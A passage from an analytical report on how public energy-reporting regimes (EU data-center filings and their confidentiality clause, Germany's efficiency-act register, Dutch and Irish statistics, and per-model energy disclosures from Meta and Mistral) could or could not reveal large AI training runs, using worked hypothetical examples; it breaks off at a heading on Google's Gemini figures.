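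National authorities and the Commission can see individual filings well before the public sees the totals. If the large run ended on August 31, 2025, its operator's filing was due on May 15, 2026. With an 18-month reporting lag, the public would get a total that includes the run around July 2027.

### National statistics based on electricity meters

Some countries publish more complete figures separately from the EED. Ireland's Central Statistics Office, for example, calculates data centers' quarterly electricity consumption from meter readings. These figures don't depend on operators filing reports, but they cover the sector as a whole and don't identify sites or users.

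UA.News' *Dutch data centers used 5% of electricity in 2025*, citing Anadolu Agency, reports that data centers used more than 21% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Ireland uses roughly 30 TWh a year, so that share is a little over 6 TWh. The 1.4 TWh in the EED filings for 2023 is less than a quarter of that.

Quarterly figures make a run easier to see. If the large example run took place in Ireland from January 1 to April 30, it would use 1,080 GWh in the first quarter and 360 GWh in the second.

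| | Irish data centers without the run (GWh) | Added by the small run | Added by the large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year | about 6,300 | 3.8% | 23% |
| First quarter | about 1,575 | 14% | 69% |

The small run in the table also starts on January 1 and uses 216 GWh in the first quarter. That would be a 14% rise in Irish data centers' electricity use for the quarter, enough to stand out from ordinary growth, but only if the run came on top of the work they were already doing.

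The Irish statistics office has usually published these quarterly figures together in an annual release, so a run early in the year would still take many months to appear. The quarterly breakdown helps show when the electricity was used but does little to shorten the delay.

The Dutch statistics are annual but cover nearly the whole sector, so they are useful for ruling out runs. Data centers in the Netherlands used 5,664 GWh in 2025, according to a provisional figure that UA.News attributes to the Dutch statistics office. That is about 560 GWh more than originally reported for 2024 (5,100 GWh). If both figures are right, the large example run could have been added to the 2024 load only if other data-center consumption fell by almost 900 GWh. The small run would fit within the increase and leave room for another 320 GWh of ordinary growth.

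## Germany's Energy Efficiency Act and its data-center register

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act (EnEfG), in force since November 18, 2023, requires operators to publish figures for their data centers, as the EED does, but it covers smaller facilities and has no explicit exception for trade secrets. *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (Bothe, 2026), a submission for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, reports that the government argued at the time that customers had no way to compare data centers' efficiency. Since August 2026, a national register has published some of the operators' figures online.

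### Who files, and what

The act covers data centers with a connected load of at least 300 kW, not counting redundant capacity. Mittelstand Cafe's *Energieverbrauchseffektivität von 1,2* explains that the act also covers a tenant with at least 50 kW of its own equipment in someone else's data center, as an "operator of information technology".

| Section | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 11 | Maximum PUE, reuse of waste heat, renewable electricity |
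| 12 | An energy or environmental management system |
| 13 | Yearly figures for each data center, both published and filed with the government |
| 14 | A national register that passes the filings on to the European database |
| 15 | A yearly statement to customers of the energy attributable to them |

Under Section 12, operators must continuously measure the power that a data center's main components draw. These measurements could show when a large run started and stopped, but they stay with the operator.

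Section 13 requires data-center operators to publish and file the information listed in Annex 3 by March 31 each year, covering the previous calendar year. The list includes the data center's name, owner, operator, postcode, floor area and power rating. It also includes total electricity use, PUE, waste heat and the amount of data stored and processed. It doesn't include who the customers are or what kind of computing they do.

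These thresholds may not last. A government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), would cut the act back to roughly what EU law requires. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, held the first reading on September 24, 2026, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026), and expected to vote in November. It is unclear whether the bill has passed, but the 2023 rules still apply in December 2026 unless it has taken effect.

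### What the register shows about one data center

The economics ministry first published the register in mid-August 2026. The news site Netzpolitik reported in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* that it listed 319 data centers by name and that another 166 had filed their data only anonymously. Netzpolitik puts the number of data centers that have to report at about 1,000, so the public could look up roughly a third by name, and about half were missing.

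Operators don't have to use the register to publish their figures. A guide from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, says they can also use a website or a notice posted outside the data center. Netzpolitik reports that spot checks of the websites of operators missing from the register found no figures either. The checks did not cover notices posted outside data centers.

By law, the public should be able to find a named data center's operator, postcode, power rating, yearly electricity use and PUE. Bothe reads the duty to publish as covering absolute figures, such as total electricity use, as well as ratios. It is less clear how completely the 319 entries meet this standard. Netzpolitik thinks the quality of the data needs much improvement. Its own conclusions from the entries concern PUE and heat reuse. For example, about a third of the individually reported data centers have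 a PUE above 1.5.

A report from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2025), describes a public dashboard for the register that charts total electricity use and groups data centers by the first two digits of their postcode. The dashboard is useful for regional planning, but a reader looking for an individual AI run would need electricity figures for each data center.

### The example runs in a complete entry

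Consider a hypothetical data center near Frankfurt with 100 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.2, the legal maximum for German data centers that have opened since July 2026. Its existing customers draw a steady 15 MW, cooling included. In the second year, the small example run (100 MW for 100 days) takes place there as well. The main fields of a complete entry would read:

| Field | First year | Second year |
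|---|---|---|
| Operator and postcode | unchanged | unchanged |
| Power rating of the computing equipment | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Total electricity | 131 GWh | 371 GWh |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The data center's electricity use nearly triples, and the run accounts for 65% of the second year's total. Anyone comparing the two entries would notice the increase, but a new customer drawing a steady 27 MW all year would produce the same entry.

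The entry is more informative than Microsoft's or Meta's site figures because it includes a power rating. Dividing the computing equipment's 309 GWh by its 100 MW rating gives about 3,100 full-load hours, or 35% of the year. The equipment therefore didn't run at full load all year, but the calculation can't distinguish a short run from a steady partial load. Under the EU scheme, only officials can make this calculation for each data center.

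Even without an electricity figure, the rating also rules out many sites. The small run needs about 83 MW of computing equipment, so a data center rated at 20 MW can't have hosted it alone. The large example run (500 MW for 120 days) needs 417 MW. Germany's total computing capacity was 2,980 MW in 2025, about 250 MW more than the year before, according to a study for Bitkom summarized by Mittelstand Cafe. A single site big enough for the large run would have 14% of the national total, and more capacity than the whole country added in 2025. News reports, permits and satellite images would probably reveal such a site long before its first entry in the register.

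The small run is therefore the more realistic test for Germany for now. The register would help find it only if the operator was listed by name and had reported its electricity use. If the run took place at one of the roughly 500 missing data centers, the register would contain no evidence of it.

### How soon the figures appear

The March 31 deadline gives a reporting lag of three months, half as long as Google's. The lag was longer in the register's first year, at about seven and a half months if the entries from August 2026 cover calendar 2025.

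| | Operator publishes by March 31 | Register, as in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lag | 3 months | about 7.5 months |
| Delay after a run | 3–15 months | about 7.5–19.5 months |
| Average delay, for runs ending at random times | 9 months | about 13.5 months |
| Delay if the whole large run falls in one reporting year | 3–11 months | about 7.5–15.5 months |

For a run that ended on August 31, 2025, the operator's own figure was due seven months later, and the register entry would have come out after eleven and a half months. Google's company-wide total for 2025 came out slightly sooner, ten months after the run ended, but a complete register entry would cover a single data center rather than a company that used 43.6 TWh.

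The faster column applies only if operators comply. Most apparently publish nothing, so it is a better guide to what the law requires than to what a reader can expect.

### A second public record, for waste heat

The act also provides for a public platform where potential buyers, such as district heating companies, can look for waste heat. Bitkom's *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024) lists the platform among data centers' reporting duties. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a record of a data center's waste heat over time would also be a rough record of its load.

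Under the wording proposed in the Bundesregierung's bill, Section 17 of the act would require each site's address, yearly amount of heat, maximum thermal power and "Leistungsprofile im Jahresverlauf" (power profiles over the course of the year). Unlike the yearly electricity total in the register, a profile based on measurements could show the small run as a plateau of roughly 100 MW lasting a little over three months.

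In practice, the profile is unlikely to be that revealing. A heating company wants to know how much heat to expect in future winters, so an operator has good reason to submit a typical year instead of a measured one. Under the bill, operators could skip an update if nothing important had changed or if their last submission was less than four years old. A run lasting 100 days could easily begin and end between two submissions. The platform may also withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger public security.

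### What customers learn about their own electricity use

Section 15 comes closest to identifying which user consumed the electricity. Since January 2024, it has required operators that provide services to customers to tell each customer how much energy per year is directly attributable to them. IEEKN (2024), an initiative for company energy-efficiency networks, lists this requirement among the act's main duties for data centers, separately from the register.

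The statement goes only to the customer. The act doesn't require anyone to publish it, and Annex 3 has no field for it, so it doesn't reach the register or the European database. Bothe points out that customers need the figure to calculate their Scope 3 emissions for sustainability reports. Such a report would combine the data center's emissions with those of the customer's other suppliers.

Suppose a developer rents a 100 MW data center for the small example run and leaves when the run is finished. The developer's statement would show 240 GWh, all of it used by the run. If the developer instead kept the machines busy at the same power for the whole year, the statement would show 876 GWh, and the run would be 27% of it. The remaining 636 GWh could be experiments, other training runs or a chatbot service. Someone with only the statement could not tell which, though the developer would know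 from its own records.

The statement's meaning also depends on who the operator's customer is. If a cloud company rents the data center and an AI developer rents chips from the cloud company, the operator sends the statement to the cloud company. It covers everything the cloud company runs there for all of its customers.

Even a statement for the right customer can give a figure that differs from the run's full energy use. At a PUE of 1.2, the small run's computing equipment uses 200 GWh, and cooling and losses add 40 GWh. An operator could reasonably treat only the 200 GWh as directly attributable, since customers share the cooling system. In a colocation data center, meters can measure the electricity each tenant's equipment uses. A cloud company whose customers share servers has to divide the electricity among them by some rule, which the customer may not know.

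### What the amendment would change

The cabinet adopted the bill on June 24, 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Data centre update*, 2026). The table below compares the bill's main provisions for data centers with those of the 2023 act.

| | Act of 2023 | Bill of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | from 300 kW of connected load | from 500 kW of installed computing equipment |
| Filing deadline | March 31 | March 31 |
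| Figures operators must publish | Annex 3 | a longer Annex 3, except trade secrets and confidential information |
| Yearly statement to customers | required | abolished |
| Maximum PUE for data centers opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
| Maximum PUE for newer ones | 1.2 within two years of opening | 1.2 within four years of opening |

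The higher size threshold doesn't affect the example runs, which are both well above it. The exception for trade secrets matters far more. The bill expands what operators must publish by adding every field in the EU regulation to Annex 3, but an operator that considers its electricity use a trade secret could leave it out.

In March 2025, Google asked the parties negotiating a coalition to change the publication rule, according to Bothe. It argued that the unlimited duty to publish was a security risk and put Germany at a disadvantage in international competition. The German Datacenter Association, which represents operators, also called for data on individual data centers to stay confidential.

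Bothe mainly objects that the exception is too broad. The EED exempts information that both EU and national law protect, while the draft he reviewed exempts information that either one protects, and German law defines trade secrets more widely than EU law. The June bill has the same wording. AlgorithmWatch and an environmental group, Umweltinstitut München, also commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that energy and water figures are generally not trade secrets worth protecting, even under the new wording. It recommends at least requiring operators to justify each omission to the authorities.

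That opinion might prevail in court, but until then each operator would decide what to leave out. The bill's penalties are also small, with fines of up to €50,000 for failing to file and none specifically for failing to publish. At an assumed price of €100 per MWh, €50,000 would pay for the electricity for one hour of the large example run.

The bill would also let the government publish filings only in aggregated and anonymous form unless the operator consents. A register with names would therefore depend on operators agreeing to it. The bill would allow the use of individual filings for research, which might give some researchers better data than the public has.

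If only regional totals remained, the small run would be hard to notice. Bitkom's study puts German data centers' electricity use at 21.3 TWh in 2025 and the Frankfurt area's share of capacity at more than a third. If Frankfurt's data centers used as much electricity per megawatt of capacity as the rest, they used about 7.9 TWh. The small run would be 3% of that total, compared with 65% of the hypothetical data center's entry.

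## The dispute over publishing figures for each EU data center

The proposal to make Germany's register anonymous follows a 2024 EU confidentiality clause, Article 5(5) of the reporting regulation, which keeps the figures for individual data centers from the public. Journalists traced the clause's origin in April 2026, and opponents have since tried to overturn it.

### How the clause entered the regulation

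The European Commission's draft of the reporting rules, *first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (December 11, 2023), called for publishing the data "in aggregated form", according to Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026). That provision alone would not have stopped someone from requesting the figures for one data center under freedom of information law.

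In a consultation that ended on January 15, 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked the Commission to block this route and proposed the same new article. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, written with the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, compares their proposals with the regulation that the Commission adopted on March 14, 2024. Article 5(5) of the regulation and Recital 12, an explanatory passage, use almost the same wording as the proposals.

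The clause requires the Commission and member states to keep all information on individual data centers in the database confidential. It also classifies that information as commercially sensitive under two laws, one on documents held by EU institutions and one on environmental information held by national authorities. An official who receives a request would normally consider whether releasing the figures would do harm, but the clause settles that question in advance.

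In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they were "obliged to keep confidential" the figures for individual data centers.

The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An anonymous EU official said the Commission had received many comments on the subject and had adopted a text reflecting them. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by British environmental lawyers, notes that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and rejected other changes that Microsoft and DigitalEurope wanted. The lawyers found no detailed explanation for the clause. The matching text is strong evidence of who wrote the clause, but it doesn't show why the Commission accepted it.

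### The industry's reasons and the replies

Microsoft's first argument was that figures for each site would show competitors which markets are growing and where to invest, because a data center's electricity use and data traffic rise with demand. This concern is reasonable, since a jump in electricity use that might reveal a training run could also reveal a new customer or an expansion.

Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. Meta and Microsoft already publish yearly electricity figures for some of their own data centers in the EU, so it is hard to argue that such a figure is always a trade secret. A colocation company whose only customer wants its electricity use kept private might have a stronger argument.

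Microsoft also argued that publishing the figures would create security risks. An attacker who knew a data center's total bandwidth could work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and detailed traffic records would help the attacker judge whether an attack was working. Energy and traffic figures could also reveal which sites are strategically important, including ones that hold government data.

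The bandwidth argument is the strongest of these, but it applies to only a few of the reported fields. The filings contain only yearly totals, so they don't pose the risk that detailed traffic records would. Landmark Chambers points out that Microsoft gave reasons for withholding some of the information, but the clause covers all of it. The lawyers also note that the Commission justified the clause only on the grounds of commercial interests, although the law has a separate exception for public security.

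The Commission's 2026 draft rules would remove the traffic fields from the filings. If they take effect, the security argument will depend mostly on energy figures, which add little to what satellite images already show about the location and size of large sites.

People close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner a third reason, that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. The Commission depends on operators' cooperation, but even with confidentiality, only about a third of the expected data centers reported in the first round.

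DigitalEurope's submission mentioned requests from NGOs as well as competitors, and AlgorithmWatch argues that the industry also wants to make it harder for residents to oppose new data centers. Microsoft said it supports greater transparency and is taking further steps toward it while protecting confidential business information.

### The conflict with the directive

Article 12 of the EED requires data centers to publish the information in Annex VII unless it is confidential. The delegated regulation, however, makes everything in the database about an individual data center confidential. AlgorithmWatch argues that this is unlawful because a delegated regulation may not contradict the directive it implements.

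The Commission could answer that the clause binds the Commission and member states, while Article 12 requires operators to publish their own figures. The European Commission's *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), the draft of the new rules, still describes that duty as in force. On this reading of the clause, an operator would post its yearly electricity use on its website while the authorities kept the same figure secret.

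This reconciles the two laws in principle, but the operators' duty has little effect unless it is enforced. Few German operators appear to have published their figures, even though German law contains no explicit exception for trade secrets. AlgorithmWatch also cites research by two campaign groups, LobbyControl and Campact, which found that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Bitkom had called for Germany to treat data on individual sites as business secrets to harmonize its law with the EU's.

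### The Aarhus Convention

The other legal objection comes from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The EU joined it in 2005. Authorities may withhold information to protect legitimate commercial interests, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and release the information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm.

Landmark Chambers cites two precedents that suggest authorities must do this weighing for each request. In a 2010 case (C-266/09), the EU's Court of Justice held that a general rule may set criteria for the decision but may not replace it. The committee that oversees the convention later found Slovakia in breach because its nuclear authority had declared whole categories of environmental information confidential, with no possibility of release.

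Schmidt and Joyner consulted ten legal scholars, who said the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who served on the Aarhus committee for 19 years, said he could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation.

The Commission could defend the clause as placing the figures under an existing exception to disclosure. For documents held by EU institutions, that exception does not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, so an official could in theory still release a figure. But the clause also orders authorities to keep all such figures confidential, which leaves officials little discretion to release any. The scholars' objection therefore seems strong, though no court has ruled on it.

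A second argument could remove the need to weigh the public interest in disclosure against commercial interests. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains that, under EU law, the public interest prevails when the information is about emissions into the environment. This argument is strong for a data center that burns gas on site but less certain for one that uses grid electricity, because the emissions come from power plants elsewhere.

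Thirty-five members of the European Parliament raised the scholars' objections in a letter to Jessika Roswall, the EU's environment commissioner, in May 2026. According to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026), the members asked the Commission to delete the clause while it was revising the regulation, and asked whether it had ever carried out a legal analysis of the clause.

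### What happened to requests for the data

The Commission had cited the confidentiality clause in response to an earlier request, so in February 2026 Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, asked for figures for each data center with a number replacing its name. The request covered Greece and, if possible, the rest of the EU. The Commission extended its deadline and then replied. Papaevangelou thanked it for the detailed response and said that further action was possible, which suggests that the Commission had not released everything.

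Removing names might not hide the largest sites. The average data center in the first reporting round used about 20 GWh a year. A data center that hosted the large example run (500 MW for 120 days) would have used at least 1,440 GWh, more than 70 times the average. Few sites in Europe are large enough to use that much.

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom in the Netherlands, made the widest attempt to obtain the data. *Data Centre Silence* (Lighthouse Reports, 2026) describes how the newsroom's reporters requested the full set of EED indicators in all 27 member states and a sample of the database from the Commission. They spent a year on this, according to *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Authorities refused most of the requests. Some countries said they didn't have the data, and others cited commercial confidentiality.

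Deleting the clause would undermine a refusal based on confidentiality, but it would not produce figures in a country that never collected them. Ireland, which has many of Europe's largest data centers, missed the first two reporting rounds, according to the Irish news site The Journal.

### The Dutch exception

Lighthouse Reports found that the Netherlands discloses more than most other member states. Green Web Foundation's *An E.E.D. update* explains that the Dutch government publishes the filings online after removing what operators marked as confidential. Readers can therefore see which companies filed and which figures they withheld.

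At the end of 2025, the Dutch Datacenter Association counted 186 commercial data centers above the EU's 500 kW threshold. Only 44 (24%) had public electricity figures, and 47 had public water figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. The count excludes data centers that banks, hospitals and other organizations run for themselves, so the share of all data centers with public figures is probably lower.

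Some operators never filed, and others left out the energy figure. Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?* reports that important fields were blank for 27 of the 104 data centers on the government's list, and that 24 of those 27 were American-owned. Google said it was withholding its figures as confidential business information. Microsoft said its reporting met the requirements and balanced transparency with security and confidentiality.

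In 2024, Dutch operators could leave commercially sensitive figures out of their filings. From 2025, they had to report these figures to the government but could still ask it not to publish them. If operators comply, officials should now have much better information than the public.

The gaps also affect local government. Dutch municipalities and provinces decide whether data centers may be built, but Techzine reports that local officials don't know how much power the hyperscalers' sites use. New applicants must wait ten years for a connection to North Holland's crowded grid. Fieke Jansen, another University of Amsterdam researcher, argues that the grid operators could provide the figures if the government asked.

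The figure for one large site has still become public. Gore-Langton reports that in the summer of 2026, the Dutch data showed that Microsoft's largest data center in the country used about 1% of national electricity. Dutch data centers used 5,100 GWh in 2024, which was 4.6% of the national total, so 1% is about 1,100 GWh. The small example run (100 MW for 100 days, or 240 GWh) would account for about 22% of that. Microsoft's own figure for Hollands Kroon is somewhat higher, but it covers a different period and the Dutch percentage is rounded.

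If the Dutch figure covers calendar 2025, its reporting lag was between five and nine months, compared with about twelve for Microsoft's own table. The figure's publication also suggests that the confidentiality clause doesn't stop a government from publishing what an operator agrees to release.

Where there are no official figures, outsiders have to estimate. In *Revealed*, Schmidt and Joyner (December 2026) estimated energy, water and emissions for thousands of European data-center projects. Such estimates help show where a large AI workload could run in the future, but they can't show how much electricity a site has used.

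### The complaint to the Aarhus committee

Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint with the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee in late September 2026. The complaint accuses the Commission of breaching the convention in how it made the rules and how it applies them. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that residents can't take part in decisions about data centers without knowing how much electricity and water the sites use.

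*Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the committee would decide in November whether the complaint was admissible. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December, and it is unclear whether the committee made one.

Admissibility would only allow the case to proceed. The committee isn't a court and can't annul an EU regulation, though a finding against the EU would put pressure on the Commission to change the clause. According to Transparency International EU, the committee has already found the EU in breach of other parts of the convention five times, and two of those cases are still open. People who hope to identify a training run from individual filings are unlikely to get those filings through this case soon.

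### What the rating labels will show

The Commission responded to demands for transparency with a public label for each data center, which it presented on September 21, 2026. Stanciuc reports that the labels will grade data centers from A to G and cover energy efficiency, water use and clean power. They won't show a data center's annual electricity use.

The energy grade depends on PUE. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), part of the March draft, gives these classes, which the Commission may have changed before September:

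| Class | PUE |
|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 |
| G | above 1.9 |

The hypothetical data center near Frankfurt would receive a B with or without the small example run, because its PUE was 1.2 in both years. The label is even less informative than the exact PUE Google publishes for its campuses, because it would not show a change within a class.

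The draft's clean-energy indicators are also unlikely to reveal a run. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Linklaters, describes two indicators based on renewable-energy certificates. One would accept certificates from any connected market zone, without requiring them to match the time of use. The other would require time-matched electricity from new generators. If the label gives the results as percentages, the size of the load will cancel out, as it does in Google's carbon-free energy scores.

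The Commission argued in its March draft that the labels allow comparisons between data centers while respecting trade secrets. Ratios are a sensible way to compare how well operators run their buildings. However, Lighthouse Reports objects that a ratio doesn't show the load a data center puts on the local grid, which can be heavy even when the data center is efficient.

The European database will create the labels automatically from the filings, so operators won't have to do any extra work. The draft lets smaller data centers and those under construction obtain a label. It amends the confidentiality clause to allow the labels but, according to AlgorithmWatch, otherwise leaves it largely intact.

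ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a news item from an EU agency, says the Commission "proposed" the scheme, although news reports in September described it as settled. Under the EED, Parliament and the Council have two months to object to such a regulation and can extend this by two more. The first deadline would have fallen in late November 2026, and an extension would run into January 2027. It is unclear whether either institution objected or asked for more time.

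If neither blocks the scheme, it should apply from August 15, 2027, the date Linklaters expected when it described the draft. Labels based on 2026 filings would then appear at least seven and a half months after the year they cover ends.

### What full publication would reveal

If the Commission deleted the clause and published every filing in full, the first benefit would be a list of the sites large enough to have hosted a run. The 770 data centers in the first reporting round used 14,088 GWh in total, so at most nine of them could have used the 1,440 GWh that the large example run needs, and at most 58 could have used the small run's 240 GWh. The filings would identify the sites, and there would probably be far fewer than these maximums. Data centers that didn't file would still be missing.

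Identifying a run at one of those sites would be harder. The table shows three hypothetical cases, all with a PUE of 1.2.

| Site | Filing without the run (GWh) | Filing with the run (GWh) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI site drawing 500 MW all year, large run | 4,380 | 4,380 | none |
| One of four data centers on a mixed campus, each drawing 60 MW, small run | 526 | 766 | 46% |
| Colocation data center with ten tenants drawing 8 MW each, small run | 701 | 941 | 34% |

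**Dedicated site.** In the first case, the run replaces other AI work, so the energy figure stays the same. If the chips instead sat idle after the run, the filing would show 1,440 GWh and 2,880 full-load hours, or 120 days at full power. Those figures would match the run exactly, but a chatbot service using a third of the site's capacity all year would also produce them. A run would be easiest to find in a new site's first filing, which covers only the months since the site opened.

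The traffic fields might help distinguish training from inference. A site that answered a billion chatbot queries a day and sent 5 kilobytes for each would send about 1,800 terabytes a year. A site that downloaded a 100-terabyte dataset and trained one model on it could have far less traffic while using the same amount of electricity. But a training run spread across several sites would send large amounts of data between them, and a service that generates video would send much more than one that generates text. Traffic would therefore be weak evidence, and the Commission would stop collecting it under its draft.

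Separate filings for each building would help most for the mixed campus. The small run would raise one building's electricity use by 46%, but the whole campus's by only 11%. If the operator spread the large run evenly over all four buildings, each would use 360 GWh more than usual. Four equal increases in the same year might suggest a shared job, although installing the same new servers in every building would have a similar effect. A single report for all four buildings would hide this pattern.

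The third filing, for the colocation site, would show a large increase in electricity use and name the data center's operator, but not show which of the ten tenants used the electricity. Even if the site had only one tenant, readers would need another source, such as a building permit or a news report, to learn its name, and that tenant might be a cloud company renting the chips to an AI developer.

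## Energy figures published for a single AI model

The records described so far cover a whole building, company or country, so the reader has to guess which jobs used the electricity. Some AI developers have published the energy use or emissions of a single named model. These figures can separate a run from the company's other work, which almost no building record can do. However, they usually leave out the building, and outsiders can seldom check them.

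### Llama 3.1's model card

Meta released the Llama 3.1 family of language models on July 23, 2024, with a model card, the technical summary that developers publish alongside a model. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists the training time for all three sizes in GPU-hours (chip-hours) and the chip's rated power, 700 watts. Multiplying the two gives an energy estimate:

39.3 million GPU-hours × 700 W = 27.5 GWh

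The energy column below comes from this multiplication, and the other columns come from Meta. Each model's name includes its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, in billions.

| Model | GPU-hours (millions) | Energy at rated power (GWh) | Location-based emissions (tons) | Market-based emissions (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.46 | 1.0 | 420 | 0 |
| 70B | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2,040 | 0 |
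| 405B | 30.84 | 21.6 | 8,930 | 0 |
| Total | 39.3 | 27.5 | 11,390 | 0 |

Meta's market-based emissions are zero because it matches all its electricity use with renewable purchases. The location-based emissions add little information beyond the GPU-hours. Dividing these emissions by the energy used gives about 0.41 tons per MWh for all three models, so Meta either trained them all on one grid or applied one average factor. Readers can't tell which, so they can't use the emissions to work out where Meta trained the models.

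### What the 27.5 GWh leaves out

The estimate covers only the AI chips and assumes they drew their full rated power the whole time. The 700 watts is the H100's rated power with nothing added, although Meta's description of it as "adjusted for power usage efficiency" suggests that it includes cooling.

The card links to a paper for its method. A user called mrchrisadams pointed out on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the card, that the linked paper appears to be about Google (*What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*). In that 2022 paper, Google researchers estimated machine learning's share of their company's energy use. The same user found a fuller account in Meta's paper on the earlier Llama 2, which left out the energy used by cooling, by the network between the chips, and by the rest of each server. Meta probably made similar exclusions for Llama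 3.1.

Epoch AI's multipliers for Grok 4 account for other hardware, cooling and the chips' average draw. Applying them as a rough correction raises 27.5 GWh to about 50 GWh, about a fifth of the small example run (240 GWh). A developer that reported the small run the way Meta does would list about 188 million GPU-hours. From that, a reader would calculate 131 GWh, little more than half of what the facility's meter recorded.

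Published estimates can get even the simple multiplication wrong. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, put the electricity for the 405B model at "over 11 GWh", about half of what Meta's figures imply. It also attributed the whole model family's GPU-hours to that model.

The card also covers only the training of the released models. Meta doesn't mention trial runs or abandoned runs, and it doesn't say whether the GPU-hours include time that chips sat idle during failures. According to *Machine Learning Research*, a July 2026 summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, environmental assessments of language models typically focus on the final runs and leave out other development work. If final runs took as small a share of Meta's research computing as Ostrovsky found at other developers (less than a quarter), and energy use is proportional to spending, developing Llama 3.1 used at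 least 200 GWh, close to the energy use of the small example run.

The card's main advantage is speed. Meta published it with the model, so the only delay after the training run was the time Meta took to finish and release the model. But a developer that keeps a model to itself publishes no card, however large the training run.

### Meta's later models

Meta published the same kinds of figures for Llama 4 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on openness, lists 7.38 million GPU-hours for the two Llama 4 models, 1,999 tons of location-based emissions and zero market-based emissions. At the GPUs' rated power, the energy comes to 5.2 GWh, less than a fifth of Llama 3.1's. Stanford's graders gave Meta credit for disclosing emissions but none for energy, because it had reported power in watts, not energy. That is strict, since anyone can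 multiply the power by the GPU-hours, but a figure in megawatt-hours with a stated method would have shown whether cooling was included.

The practice seems to have lapsed in 2026. When Meta released Muse Spark in April, it described the training computation only in relative terms. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that the methods behind the model match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Because this comparison describes the methods' efficiency, readers can't derive Muse Spark's own energy use from it. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta disclosed few details about how it built the next version, Muse Spark 1.1.

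The lack of energy figures for Muse Spark might be because its weights are not public. But Meta does publish the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model from August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* describes the model's architecture, memory needs and test scores at length, but apparently doesn't give GPU-hours, energy or emissions. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark by training it on the larger model's outputs, so even a full energy figure for Muse Glimmer would probably have left out the energy used to train Muse Spark.

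### Mistral's life-cycle study

The French developer Mistral commissioned a much broader study of its model Large 2. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts the model's emissions at 20,400 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the study with support from ADEME, France's environment agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* calls it the first audited study of its kind from a major AI company.

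The study's boundary covers almost everything that Meta's card leaves out, including cooling, ordinary processors and server manufacturing. Its figures for electricity emissions are location-based. The estimate for chip manufacturing is the least certain, because no reliable inventory of the chips' materials and emissions exists and the study had to approximate them.

The study has a serious drawback for detecting a run, because the 20,400 tons cover both training and use. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, transcribed Mistral's chart of the breakdown. Training and inference together account for 85.5% of the emissions, hardware manufacture for 11% and users' devices for 3%. Willison found it frustrating that the chart combines training and inference, since people ask about that split whenever models' energy use comes up.

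Mistral also gives a figure for use alone, 1.14 grams for a 400-token response from its assistant Le Chat (a token is a word or part of a word). With N responses of that size, training and everything else would account for

20,400 tons − N × 1.14 grams

A billion responses would account for about 6% of the total, and ten billion for 56%. Mistral doesn't publish the number of responses. It suggests that companies could keep inference's share of a model's impact internal and disclose it only if they wish.

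Converting Mistral's emissions to electricity is no easier than it was for Microsoft or Alphabet. The 85.5% comes to about 17,400 tons. For training and inference combined, that would be 58 GWh at the emission factor implied by Microsoft's figures for North America, or 30 GWh at the factor for Asia. The period is also unclear. Mistral says the total covers the situation in January 2025 "after 18 months of usage", but it had released Large 2 only six months earlier.

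### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

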